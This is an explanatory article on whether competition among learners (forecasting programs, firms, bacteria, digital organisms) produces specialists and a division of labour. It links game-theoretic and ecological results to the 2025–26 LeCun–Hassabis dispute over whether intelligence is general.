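# Does competition among learners produce specialists, and is intelligence general or specialized?

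## What is the question, and where did it come from?

Learning systems that compete with one another sometimes become good at different things, although nobody divided the work among them. For example, eight identical computer programs might compete to forecast the price of a cryptocurrency. The market rises on some days and falls, drifts sideways or swings wildly on others. Each day, every program picks a forecasting rule, such as extending the recent trend or betting that the price will return to its average. The program with the most accurate forecast wins, and only the winner updates its record of which rules work in which kind of market. At first, luck determines the winner. But a program that wins on a rising day then has slightly better information about rising days than the other seven, so it is more likely to win the next one, and each further win adds to its lead. After several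 hundred days, one program may be the best forecaster in rising markets and another in falling ones.

Biologists see a similar pattern when species that compete for food come to eat different parts of the supply. In the winter of 2025–26, the pattern became part of a public argument among AI researchers about whether general intelligence exists.

### Learners, competition and limits

A learner is any system that changes its behavior with experience, such as a trained model, a software agent, an animal, or one part of a larger network. A niche is a task, a condition, or a group of users that a learner can serve. In the forecasting contest, the niches are the four kinds of market.

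Learners can compete for reward, data or customers, and it matters which. Two programs compete for reward if a prize that goes to one is lost to the other. They compete for data if winning determines which of them learns from the day's result. AI companies compete for customers, and a company that loses users loses revenue and perhaps also usage records that could have improved its model. A contest is winner-take-all when only the best performer gets the reward, the data or the update. The forecasting contest is winner-take-all because it updates only the winner, and this rule contributes a lot to the gap between the programs. If all eight could learn from every day's prices, a lucky first win would no longer give the winner better information than the rest, and the gap would be much less likely to grow.

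A trade-off exists when getting better at one task makes a learner worse at another. For example, the rule that extends the trend does well in a rising market for the same reason that it does badly in a sideways one. A capacity limit is a bound on memory, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), computation, time or data. Capacity limits often cause trade-offs, because memory spent on one task isn't available for the next, but a limit the learner never reaches has no such effect. A program with room for only one rule can't avoid the trade-off between market rules, while a program can avoid it if it has room for a separate rule for each kind of market and a way to recognize which market it faces.

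In game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, a Nash equilibrium is a state in which no competitor gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. If two equally good forecasters split the prize for rising markets while an equal prize for falling markets goes unclaimed, they are not at a Nash equilibrium, because either would earn more by switching to falling markets.

### Specialists without a division of labor

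Individual specialization means that a learner is much better at some tasks than at others. A division of labor means that different learners in a population specialize in different tasks. The two are easy to confuse, but a population can have the first without the second. If all eight programs became experts on rising markets and forecast everything else badly, each would be a specialist, but there would be no division of labor, and the population would have no good forecaster on a falling day.

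The difference affects how researchers should read their measurements. One common score, the Specialization Index (SI), runs from 0, when a learner spreads its attention evenly over the niches, to 1, when all of it goes to a single niche. With $R$ niches and a share $\alpha_r$ of attention on niche $r$, the formula is

$$SI = 1 - \frac{H}{\log R}, \qquad H = -\sum_r \alpha_r \log \alpha_r$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how even the spread is. A program that splits its attention equally between two of four markets scores 0.5. Now compare two populations: in one, all eight programs attend only to rising markets, and in the other, two programs attend to each of the four markets. The average SI is 1 in both. A high average is therefore good evidence of specialists and no evidence, taken by itself, of a division of labor.

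Biologists have scores that do separate the two cases. *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour*, a simulation study of groups whose members choose between foraging and nursing, defines division of labor as consistency within individuals combined with variability between them. Its main measure is

$$D = \frac{\bar{q}}{p_1^2 + p_2^2} - 1$$

Here $\bar{q}$ is the proportion of choices in which an individual repeats its previous task, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the overall frequencies of the two tasks. The denominator is the rate of repetition expected by chance. If all eight individuals always forage, they repeat their task every time, but the rate expected by chance is also 1, so $D$ is 0. If four always forage and four always nurse, the denominator falls to one half and $D$ rises to 1. If all eight toss a fair coin at every choice, $D$ is 0 again.

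The word "specialist" has more than one meaning in this literature. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, a study of wasp colonies, scores each forager by how far its choice of loads (fluid, pulp or flesh) overlaps with the population average. On that index, the eight experts on rising markets would not count as specialized, because each matches the average perfectly, although they are specialized relative to the tasks available.

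Doing mostly one thing also doesn't necessarily mean being good at it. In *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, Dornhaus (2008) measured how much work individual ants completed per unit of time in four tasks, including foraging for honey and carrying brood to a new nest. The ants that concentrated on a task were not reliably faster at it. $D$ captures only who does what, so it can't establish that anyone has become better at anything. The same is true of the SI when a researcher computes it from a learner's attention or preferences instead of its performance.

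### The dispute over general intelligence

The dispute is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which people often describe as an AI that can do everything a human can. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent twelve years at Meta, had objected to the term for some time. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes his February 2025 talk in Paris, in which he said human intelligence is "quite specialized" and AGI is therefore a misnomer. He preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence," or AMI.

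The public exchange began ten months later with a remark LeCun made in a podcast interview, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*, which appeared on 15 December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He held that the term actually means human-level intelligence, and that humans are specialists who only seem general to themselves.

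Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X the same month, calling LeCun "just plain incorrect" and saying he had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but argued that brains are extremely general because an architecture like theirs can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

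Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined the reply's term "universal intelligence" in 2007 as success across all computable environments, a standard that no human comes near. The part of the reply about what is learnable in theory relies on the Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory. A system is Turing-complete if it could carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory. Hassabis described brains and AI foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses) as approximate Turing machines.

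In January 2026, a separate line of research linked the dispute over general and specialized intelligence to competition among learners. In an experiment with an algorithm named NichePopulation, initially identical forecasting programs competed and came to favor different conditions. The algorithm's designer argued that competition alone is enough to make learners specialize, with no communication between them and no reward for being different.

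LeCun then put his case in writing in February 2026, with Judah Goldfeder of Columbia University, Philippe Wyder of the startup Distyl and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv of New York University. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way and that AI research should stop treating generality as its goal.

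They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. They also respond directly to Hassabis and Musk and deny the charge of confusion. They argue that humans have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to adapt to any computable task, at least under real limits of memory, time and attention.

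Hassabis and LeCun still disagreed after the exchange. Later in 2026, The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reported that Hassabis thought AGI might arrive within five years, while LeCun maintained that current AI isn't intelligent.

### Three claims in one argument

This history involves the claims that competition produces specialists, that limited resources produce specialists, and that intelligence is specialized rather than general. Each could be true while the others are false, even though the first two can be read as an argument for the third.

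One claim is that competition alone produces specialists in a population of learners. "Alone" means without assigned roles, initial differences between the learners, or a bonus from the designer for staying in a niche. The claim would be wrong if competing learners usually crowded into the same niche, or if one of them became the best at everything. To test it, an experimenter has to remove the competition, keep the rest of the set-up the same, and see whether specialists still appear. A strong version of the claim would also require a division of labor, and the example of the eight experts on rising markets shows why.

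Another claim is that limited resources force specialization, even without competition. A single program with room for only one forecasting rule has to favor some markets over others. But the programs in the opening contest could have enough memory for all four markets and still specialize, because when they lose, they don't get the updates they would have learned from. So an experiment on competition may not test the claim about resources.

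Specialization is also a matter of degree. A learner is "forced to specialize" whether a limit confines it to one task out of four or allows it a million tasks but no more. Hassabis and LeCun both accept that a finite system specializes somewhat. They disagree about how much that matters and whether such a system should still be called "general".

The last claim is that either of these, if true, shows that intelligence is not general. That depends on what "general" means, and the participants use the word in different senses. It can mean breadth of skill (the number of different things a system already does well), the ability to learn new tasks, or computational universality (the power in principle to carry out any computation). Hassabis was relying on computational universality when he invoked Turing machines, but Goldfeder and colleagues also quote an earlier definition of AGI from him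 that describes breadth of skill, a system able to do nearly any cognitive task that humans can do.

They sort the AGI definitions they survey by whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks are all tasks, all human tasks, or only the important ones in either group. They place SAI on the learning side. They say it comes closest to the view of François Chollet, an AI researcher who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. They differ from him partly over vocabulary, since they refuse to call such an ability general, and partly over his use of human intelligence as the benchmark.

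A town's doctor and plumber illustrate the difference between these senses. Each is hopeless at the other's job. They specialize and divide the labor, surely partly because time for training is limited. This is strong evidence that neither has skills broad enough to do everything, but watching them work won't settle whether the plumber could have learned medicine.

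## When does game theory predict that competitors will divide the work?

A game theorist can work out part of the answer without an experiment, by listing each competitor's choices and the payoffs from every combination, then finding the Nash equilibria. If every equilibrium puts different learners in different niches, competition gives them a reason to divide the work. If there is also an equilibrium in which they all behave alike, something besides competition must determine which equilibrium they reach.

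### Choosing a niche

In the simplest game, each of $N$ learners picks one of $R$ niches, and the $k$ learners in a niche split its value $V$ equally, so each gets $V/k$. Suppose eight forecasters choose among four kinds of market, each worth 1. If all eight pick rising markets, each earns 1/8, and any one of them could earn 1 by moving to an empty market. If two forecasters pick each market, each forecaster earns 1/2. A forecaster that moved would be the third in its new market and earn only 1/3, so none has a reason to move. Competition can therefore spread learners over the niches without giving each learner a niche of its own.

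A learner gains by moving from a niche with $k$ occupants to an equally valuable one with $m$ occupants only if $m + 1 < k$. At equilibrium, the numbers of learners in equally valuable niches therefore differ by at most one, so eight learners in four such niches must settle at two each. There are 2,520 ways to assign the learners to the niches in pairs, and the game favors none of them.

When niches differ in value, competitors spread out less evenly and may not spread out at all. Suppose rising markets are worth 5 and the other three are still worth 1. Five forecasters in rising markets and one in each of the others is an equilibrium, with everybody earning 1. But if rising markets are worth 10, all eight forecasters stay there, because an eighth of 10 is 1.25 and an empty market is worth only 1. All eight then specialize in the same niche, so they don't divide the work. This happens whenever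 an equal share of the most valuable niche is worth more than having the next-best niche alone.

The niche game belongs to a class called congestion games, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. In a congestion game, the payoff from using a resource depends only on how many players use it. Rosenthal's proof that such games have an equilibrium works by finding a single number, the potential, that keeps track of everybody's incentives at once. For the niche game it is

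$$\Phi = \sum_{r}\sum_{j=1}^{k_r}\frac{V_r}{j}$$

where $k_r$ is the number of learners in niche $r$. When a learner moves from a niche with $k$ occupants to one with $m$, $\Phi$ changes by $V/(m+1) - V/k$ (for niches of equal value), which is exactly what the learner gains. So every move that pays the mover also raises $\Phi$. There are only finitely many arrangements, so if learners move one at a time, the moves must come to an end, and they can end only at an equilibrium. With all eight forecasters in one market, $\Phi$ is about 2.72. The first to leave raises it by 7/8, and after six such moves there are two in each market and $\Phi$ is 6.

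Real learners probably won't agree on what each niche is worth. Milchtaich (1996) studied games in which crowding lowers each player's payoff by a different amount. These games still have an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, and some sequence of best replies leads there from any starting point. But other sequences can cycle, which can't happen when every player has the same payoff function.

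### How identical learners come to differ

Two forecasters per market is an equilibrium that treats identical learners differently. Another equilibrium treats them alike. If each of the eight picks a market at random, with probability 1/4 for each, then the four markets look equally good to every forecaster and none can gain by changing its odds. The expected payoff is

$$\frac{1-(3/4)^8}{8\cdot\frac{1}{4}} \approx 0.45$$

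This is a little under 1/2 because a market is empty about 10% of the time, and nobody gets its value then. Game theorists call an equilibrium "mixed" if competitors randomize and "pure" if they don't. The mixed equilibrium has no specialists, so we can't tell from the list of equilibria alone whether competition divides the work.

The two differ in how they respond to a small disturbance. Suppose one forecaster leans slightly toward rising markets. Rising markets are now a little more crowded for the other seven, so they shift away, which makes rising markets better for the first forecaster. Its lean then grows instead of returning to even odds.

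Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, proved a version of this idea for multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule. A learner using this rule keeps a probability for each option. After each round, it multiplies each probability by a factor that is smaller the worse the option did, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. They showed that in every congestion game, such learners converge to "weakly stable" equilibria, and that in almost all congestion games those equilibria are pure.

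*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) defines an equilibrium as weakly stable if, when any one randomizing player is fixed on a single option, every other randomizing player remains indifferent among the options it was using. The random equilibrium of the eight forecasters fails this test. Once one forecaster commits to rising markets, any other expects a payoff of about 0.31 there and about 0.50 in each of the other markets. In this game, only the arrangements with two forecasters per market pass.

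In a smaller case, two learners choose between niches A and B. Each incurs a loss of 1/2 when alone in a niche and 1 when sharing it. Both update by multiplying each probability by one minus the learning rate times the expected loss, with a learning rate just below 1. The first learner initially chooses A 60% of the time and the second 50%. After one update, the figures are 60% and 40%. The next two updates bring them to 69% and 31%, then 84% and 16%, as the learners move toward occupying one niche each.

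If both start at 60%, both move to 50% and stay there, because identical learners that see the same costs can't become different under a deterministic rule. Panageas and Piliouras studied a continuous-time version of the rule with costs that rise linearly with crowding. They proved that the starting points from which learners fail to reach a stable equilibrium have measure zero, so learners with a randomly drawn starting point will almost surely reach one. Experiments with identical programs, however, do start at one of these exceptional points. If the learners in them respond to the options they actually drew rather than to expected costs, chance makes them differ after the first round.

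The speed of learning matters too. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, compared the linear rule in the example with an exponential version, which multiplies each probability by (1 − learning rate) raised to the power of the cost. Researchers often treat the two as interchangeable, but with a learning rate just below 1, the exponential version overshoots. If both learners start at 60% on A and the learning rate is $1 - e^{-10}$, both go to 36%, then to 70%, then to 24%, so they keep crowding into the same niche. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that almost all starts of this kind end in a permanent back-and-forth, and that the behavior can be chaotic when the niches have different costs. The linear version converges in every congestion game as long as its multiplying factors stay positive. So even with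 two learners and two niches, the same incentives can lead to a division of labor or to endless switching, depending on which version the learners use.

People show some of the same pattern. In Duffy and Hopkins (2004), *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, six students repeatedly chose whether to enter a market or stay out. Staying out always paid \$8. Entering paid \$10.20 to a lone entrant, \$8.20 each to two entrants, and \$6.20 each to three. In a pure equilibrium, two of the six always enter and the other four always stay out. Duffy and Hopkins proved that two common models of learning lead to this "sorting" in the long run because the mixed equilibria are saddle points. Play can approach one for a while, but random noise eventually pushes it away.

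Nine groups played 100 rounds each. Three groups learned only their own payoffs, three also learned the payoff rule and the total number of entrants, and three saw every individual's choice as well. Two groups in the last condition sorted perfectly, one from round 54 on and the other from round 85. None of the other seven had fully sorted over the last ten rounds, though several were getting closer. Sorting was slow and depended on players seeing individual choices, although the learning models had given no reason to expect this information to help. The small stakes may have slowed sorting, since at equilibrium an entrant earns only 20 cents more than someone who stays out.

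### Dividing a limited effort

The niche game lets each learner pick only one niche, so it builds in specialization. It explains why specialists spread out across niches, but not why they specialize. Explaining that requires a game in which learners can also be generalists.

Suppose each learner can divide one unit of effort among the four niches however it likes. The learner that puts the most effort into a niche takes its whole value of 1, and ties split it. Limiting each learner's capacity to one unit forces a trade-off between niches.

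If all eight learners spread their effort evenly, with 1/4 in each niche, they tie in every niche and earn 1/2 each. But a learner that switches to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) gives up one niche and wins the other three outright, for a payoff of 3, so spreading evenly is not an equilibrium.

Now suppose all eight learners specialize, two to a niche, each putting all its effort there. Each again earns 1/2. A specialist that moves all its effort to another niche joins a three-way tie and earns 1/3. One that splits its effort earns nothing, because every niche still has a learner with a full unit in it. This is a strict equilibrium, because any learner that deviates alone earns less. The learners specialize because this arrangement is stable, even though they earn no more than they did as generalists.

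With four learners, one per niche, specialization is still an equilibrium, but a weak one. A learner with no rival in its niche loses nothing by letting its effort there drop to a half. Once it does, a neighbor can keep its own niche with a little effort and take the first learner's niche too. Crowding prevents this because a specialist that has rivals in its niche can't reduce its effort there without losing to them.

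With only two learners, there is no equilibrium unless they randomize. Whatever one does, the other can give up the niche where its rival has put the most effort, shift that effort to the remaining three, and win all three. So at an equilibrium without randomizing, each would need a payoff of at least 3, but the four niches are worth only 4 in total. This two-player contest is the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921. It is usually described as commanders dividing troops among battlefields, but Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti (2020), in *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game*, list among its applications drug companies dividing research budgets among potential drugs and species competing for ecological niches.

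The game does have mixed equilibria, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues worked out how to construct them for more than two players. With two rivals and four equal niches, one equilibrium strategy is to group the niches into two pairs and draw a number $x$ at random between 0 and 1. The learner then puts $x/2$ of its effort into each niche of one pair and $(1-x)/2$ into each niche of the other, so it never puts more than half of its effort into one niche.

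With four rivals and four niches, the equilibrium they construct is much more lopsided. The chance that a learner puts at most a fraction $x$ of its effort into a given niche is $x^{1/3}$. The average effort per niche is 1/4, but the median is only 1/8, and in about 83% of draws a learner puts more than half its effort into a single niche. Learners concentrate more when there are more rivals because a moderate effort is less likely to be the highest of four than the higher of two.

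However, these learners are specialized only within a round. Each draws a new allocation every round, so the niche that gets most of its effort in one round may get almost none in the next, and over time the learner is a generalist. The same game with four learners therefore has an equilibrium with lasting specialists and another with none, and the stability results for congestion games don't automatically apply to it.

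This result probably depends mostly on the winner taking everything. If the same eight learners instead split each of the four niches in proportion to effort, an even spread becomes an equilibrium. Each extra bit of effort in a niche brings in less than the last, so a learner does best to keep its efforts level. Two specialists per niche is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could raise its payoff from 0.50 to about 0.53 by spreading its effort evenly over the four niches. The capacity limit and the number of rivals are the same in both versions. Under winner-take-all, effort that falls short of the best rival's earns nothing, which penalizes breadth far more than the capacity limit does.

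### When breadth is expensive

In the divided-capacity game, a learner's total effort is fixed. Companies and content creators can often do more of everything by spending more, so the prediction for them depends on how fast costs rise as they broaden their work.

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, analyzed this question for producers who make films, songs or articles for a platform such as Netflix or Spotify. A user's tastes are a list $u$ of nonnegative numbers, and a piece of content is a list $p$ with the same number of entries. The content's value to the user is the inner product $\langle u, p\rangle$, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The platform shows each user the content that user values most. A producer's profit is the number of users it wins minus a production cost of $\|p\|^{\beta}$, where $\|p\|$ is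 the length of $p$ as a vector and $\beta \geq 1$ sets how steeply cost rises with that length. The direction of $p$ represents the content's genre, and its length represents the content's quality.

If one user cares only about drama and another only about comedy, their taste vectors are at right angles. Giving the drama fan a value of $q$ takes the content $(q, 0)$, which costs $q^{\beta}$. Giving both users $q$ takes $(q, q)$, which has length $\sqrt{2}\,q$ and so costs $2^{\beta/2}$ times as much. Adding the second user therefore raises the cost by 41% at $\beta = 1$, doubles it at $\beta = 2$, and quadruples it at $\beta = 4$.

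Suppose all the producers make the same blend of drama and comedy, and compete on quality until the expected audience just covers the cost. If one of them drops the comedy and keeps the drama as good as before, its expected audience falls by half and its cost falls by a factor of $2^{\beta/2}$. The change is profitable when $2^{\beta/2} > 2$, which means $\beta > 2$. Producers therefore keep sharing a single genre exactly when $\beta \leq 2$, which matches the threshold that Jagadeesan and colleagues proved.

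Similar tastes make specialization harder. For two equal groups of users whose taste vectors are at an angle $\theta$, the threshold with ordinary Euclidean length is

$$\beta^* = \frac{2}{1-\cos\theta}$$

This gives 2 at 90 degrees, 4 at 60 degrees, and almost 15 at 30 degrees. When the angle is small, content that suits one group also suits the other fairly well, so a producer saves little by dropping either group.

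Their general condition covers any number of users. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of all combinations of user values that a producer can deliver with content of length at most 1. Raise each value to the power $\beta$ to get the set $\mathcal{S}^{\beta}$, and let $\bar{\mathcal{S}}^{\beta}$ be its convex hull, which adds every weighted average of points in the set. An equilibrium with a single genre exists if and only if

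$$\max_{y\in\mathcal{S}^{\beta}}\prod_{i} y_i \;=\; \max_{y\in\bar{\mathcal{S}}^{\beta}}\prod_{i} y_i$$

The equation means that no average over different kinds of content scores higher than the best single kind, where the score is the product of the users' values, each raised to the power $\beta$. For the drama and comedy fans at $\beta = 4$, the best single kind gives each user a value of $1/\sqrt{2}$. The fourth power of that is 1/4, so the score is 1/16. Pure drama, $(1, 0)$, and pure comedy, $(0, 1)$, are unchanged by the fourth power, and their average is $(1/2, 1/2)$, which scores 1/4. This is higher than 1/16, so a single genre can't last. At $\beta = 2$, both sides of the equation equal 1/4, so a single genre can last.

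This condition doesn't depend on the number of producers, which is surprising because two rivals and eight behaved so differently in the earlier games. When more producers enter, each has a lower chance of winning with content of a given quality, so producers put less effort into quality until the expected audience justifies the effort again. The comparison between a blend and a pure genre stays the same. If this model is right, adding competitors won't produce specialists where breadth takes little extra effort.

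The way costs combine across skills matters as much as $\beta$. If a producer's cost depends only on its best dimension (the maximum norm), it can make a good drama equally good as a comedy at no extra cost, and a single-genre equilibrium exists at every $\beta$. When $\beta = 1$, a single-genre equilibrium exists for every norm. Specialists gain nothing unless the trade-off between skills is steep, so a cost that merely rises with breadth isn't enough.

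Jagadeesan and colleagues also estimated the threshold from 100,000 ratings that 943 users gave to 1,682 films in the MovieLens dataset. The estimate generally fell as they used more dimensions to describe users' tastes, presumably because finer descriptions reveal more differences between people. These estimates describe the audience but don't show that film producers behave as the model predicts, since the costs are assumed and the data contain no producers' decisions.

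A larger caveat is that, as with the mixed Blotto equilibria, the prediction is about the variety of content on the platform and not about any producer sticking to a genre. The game has no pure equilibrium, because a producer tied with another can always win by being very slightly better. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore looked at equilibria in which every producer draws its content from the same probability distribution, so all the producers are identical before the draw. They count it as specialization if that distribution includes more than one genre.

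Producers also specialize only partially when genres split. With two producers, the drama fan and the comedy fan, and $\beta$ above 2, there is an equilibrium in which all content has the same quality and its genre can be any blend of drama and comedy. Half of the content falls within 15 degrees of an even blend, and only about 13% falls within 15 degrees of pure drama or pure comedy. Producers cater entirely to one of the two users only in the limit of infinitely many producers. The number of producers therefore affects how far apart the genres are, but not whether they split.

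Variety benefits the producers, at least. With a single genre, their profit is always zero. In the two-producer equilibrium at $\beta = 4$, each producer expects to win one user, who brings in revenue of 1, at a cost of 1/2, leaving a profit of 1/2. Producers in different genres compete less directly, so they don't have to spend all their revenue competing for users.

### Why sellers cluster, and when they move apart

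Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether competition makes rivals alike or different, and the most famous early answer was that it makes them alike. Hotelling (1929) considered two sellers of the same good who choose where to stand along a line of customers, in *Stability in Competition*. *Hotelling's Law*, a short account of the idea, uses the classic example of ice-cream vendors on a beach.

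Suppose both vendors charge the same fixed price and everyone walks to the nearer one. If they stand a quarter of the way in from each end, each serves half the beach, and the average walk is as short as two vendors can make it. But the left-hand vendor can serve nearly three-quarters of the beach by moving right until it is almost next to its rival. The rival has the same incentive to move inward. Neither can gain by moving only when they stand side by side at the center, where each again serves half the customers but the average walk is twice as long. A vendor that moves a tenth of the beach away from the center serves only 45% of the customers. Hotelling thought the same incentive made products and political parties resemble one another.

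The position on the beach can represent any characteristic of a product, and the center can represent a product aimed at the average customer. The vendors cluster there because a vendor that moves toward the middle keeps its distant customers, who still have no closer vendor. In the divided-capacity game, by contrast, a learner that slightly neglects a niche can lose it altogether.

Two vendors who compete only on location cluster at a single point and so offer the same thing, but this also depends on there being only two of them. If three stood at the center, any one of them could move just outside the group and take almost half the beach instead of a third. No other arrangement of three is stable either. Four vendors can divide the beach by settling in two pairs, one a quarter of the way in from each end, much as the eight forecasters divided the markets.

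In Hotelling's original model, the sellers also set prices, and economists found a flaw in this part of his argument in 1979. When two sellers stand close together, each can capture the whole market by slightly undercutting the other, so no stable pair of prices exists. To get stable prices wherever the sellers stand, the economists made the customer's travel cost rise with the square of the distance. In that version, the sellers move to opposite ends of the line.

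For example, suppose the good costs nothing to make and a trip along the whole line costs a customer 1. With the sellers at opposite ends, each charges 1 and serves half the customers, for a profit of 0.50. If one seller moves a quarter of the way toward the other, its share rises to about 54%, as Hotelling's reasoning suggests. But the sellers are now closer substitutes, so price competition lowers its price to about 0.81. The lower price outweighs the gain in customers, and its profit falls to 0.44. If both sellers were at the center, they would have to give the good away.

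## What have experiments with organisms and simulated agents found?

Biologists have studied competition and specialization for over a century, and they can test predictions by putting competitors together in a flask or a lake. In many of their experiments, populations change through natural selection rather than individual learning. For example, the descendants of a single bacterium may live in several different ways after a few days.

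### Competitive exclusion

*The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) summarizes ecologists' best-known claim about competition as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations don't interbreed, occupy precisely the same niche and share the same territory, the one that multiplies even slightly faster will eventually replace the other completely. Hardin added that no two growth rates are ever exactly equal, so one population always has this advantage.

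He compared the process to a bank with two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half of each balance. If they start out equal, the second depositor will hold 99.9% of the money after about 70,000 years. That is a short time in evolution, and a field biologist could not measure a difference that small.

The principle allows either that one species eliminates the other or that the two differ in how they live. It doesn't predict which will happen, and it doesn't require any species to change. If ten species reach an island and five die out because their diets are too similar to the others', the five survivors will eat different foods even though none changed its diet. Hardin thought the same logic applied to business, where unrestricted competition ends in monopoly unless a firm protects itself, for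 example by selling a slightly different product.

Many biologists call this "Gause's principle", after experiments that G. F. Gause published in 1934. Hardin objected that Gause had drawn no such general conclusion and had credited the underlying theory to others. The naturalist Joseph Grinnell had stated the idea clearly in 1904.

Hardin also argued that observations alone can't prove or disprove the principle. If two similar species coexist, a believer will look for a difference that everyone has missed, and will probably find one. The nearest thing to a direct test in his paper is Thomas Park's series of experiments with two species of flour beetle in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other. Under some conditions the winner varied from trial to trial, even though Park's team kept the conditions as constant as they could.

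Plankton are harder to explain, because many species share the same open water and compete for the same few nutrients. In *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) built a mathematical model in which any number of species can coexist on four resources. Earlier proofs that coexisting species can't outnumber their resources had all assumed that growth rates are linear functions, an assumption Armstrong and McGehee considered very restrictive.

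### The shape of a trade-off

We can predict little from competitive exclusion about whether the survivors will be generalists or specialists. The ecologist Richard Levins published the standard account of which to expect in 1962. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he explains it with a graph whose axes are growth in one habitat and growth in another. Each possible type of organism is a point. A type halfway between two specialists does better than the average of the two if the outer edge of this set of points bulges outward, and worse if the edge bends inward.

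Suppose a specialist grows at a rate of 1 in its own habitat and 0 in the other. An all-rounder might manage 0.7 in both habitats if the edge bulges outward, but only 0.25 in both if it bends inward. Suppose also that the first habitat makes up 60% of the environment and that every individual passes through many patches of both. Overall growth is then the weighted average

$$0.6\,W_1 + 0.4\,W_2$$

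where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the growth rates in the two habitats. The specialist on the commoner habitat scores 0.6, so it loses to the all-rounder in the first case and beats it in the second. The specialist on the rarer habitat scores 0.4 and never wins. A steep trade-off therefore produces specialists here, but they all specialize in the same habitat and there is no division of labor.

The result changes if the whole environment switches between the two conditions from one generation to the next. Growth then multiplies over time, and the long-run rate is $W_1^{0.6}\,W_2^{0.4}$. A population of identical specialists scores 0, because a single bad generation wipes it out. With the inward-bending edge, the all-rounder still scores 0.25. A population made up of 60% one specialist and 40% the other scores about 0.51, so a mixture does best. Levins claimed only that real populations should differ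 in the direction of these optima, not that evolution would reach them.

The edge bulges outward when the difference between the two habitats is small relative to the range one individual can tolerate, and bends inward when the difference is large. Film producers in the recommender model faced much the same geometry.

Competition plays no part in Levins's calculation, because a type grows at the same rate however many others are like it. Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz (2006) point out in *The Evolution of Resource Specialization through Frequency-Dependent and Frequency-Independent Mechanisms* that his method explicitly excludes frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. The niche-choice game does have this dependence. So a trade-off can produce specialists without competition, but in steady conditions two kinds of specialist will coexist only if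 something favors whichever is rarer. Even then, gradual evolution produces such a pair under narrower conditions than those that maintain an existing pair.

### Still flasks and shaken flasks

In 1998, two biologists at Oxford tested whether identical bacteria would diversify by themselves. They started populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* from a single ancestral type, each in 6 milliliters of broth, and left some vessels still while shaking the others.

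Within three days, the still vessels contained several types that looked different when grown on a plate, and this variety lasted through the ten-day experiment. The shaken vessels developed no such variety. The review *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* describes where the three main types live. The ancestral "smooth" type stays in the broth. The "wrinkly spreader" forms a mat where the broth meets the air. Later work found that the "fuzzy spreader" builds rafts at the surface that collapse and form again, although it had first seemed to live at the bottom, where there is no oxygen.

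The biologists then took ten populations that had diversified and used a sample from each to start two new ones, one still and one shaken. The still populations stayed diverse and the shaken ones rapidly lost their variety. When the biologists stopped shaking them, the variety returned.

In another test, they introduced each type as a rare newcomer, outnumbered about 100 to 1, into a population of another type. The newcomer outgrew the residents in five of the six combinations. Being rare can help the wrinkly spreader, for example, because its mat gives it access to oxygen but becomes too heavy and sinks when too many cells join.

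The biologists concluded that competition drove the diversification. The invasion tests support this, since a rare type usually had an advantage. But competition was not enough by itself, because the bacteria in the shaken vessels also competed for food and didn't diversify. The two sets of vessels differed in the number of distinct places to live. The experiment had no version without competition, so it can't show whether different places alone would have produced some of the variety.

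Different foods can provide niches even without physical structure. Other researchers grew the same species in a uniform environment with a complex mixture of foods, and it evolved into types that used different foods. *Compost spatial heterogeneity promotes evolutionary diversification of a bacterium* (van Houte, Padfield and colleagues, 2020) studied evolution outside the laboratory flask, comparing ordinary potting compost with compost mixed with water. Specialists were more likely to evolve in the ordinary compost, while generalists dominated the watered compost.

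### When food is plentiful

In 2004, Chow, Wilke and colleagues came closer to removing competition for resources in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*. Their organisms were small computer programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for energy. A program earned energy by performing any of nine logic functions, each of which drew on its own resource. The more the other programs consumed a resource, the less a program earned from it. The environment had no spatial structure, and the ancestral program couldn't perform any of the functions.

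Every population had 3,000 organisms. Chow and colleagues varied the inflow rate of the resources over six orders of magnitude, with 25 runs at each rate. The most species evolved at intermediate rates, with up to six in a run. When resources were very scarce, the rewards were too small to make performing the functions worthwhile, and the organisms kept living on the basic energy their ancestor had used. When resources were very abundant, a single fast-copying species took over.

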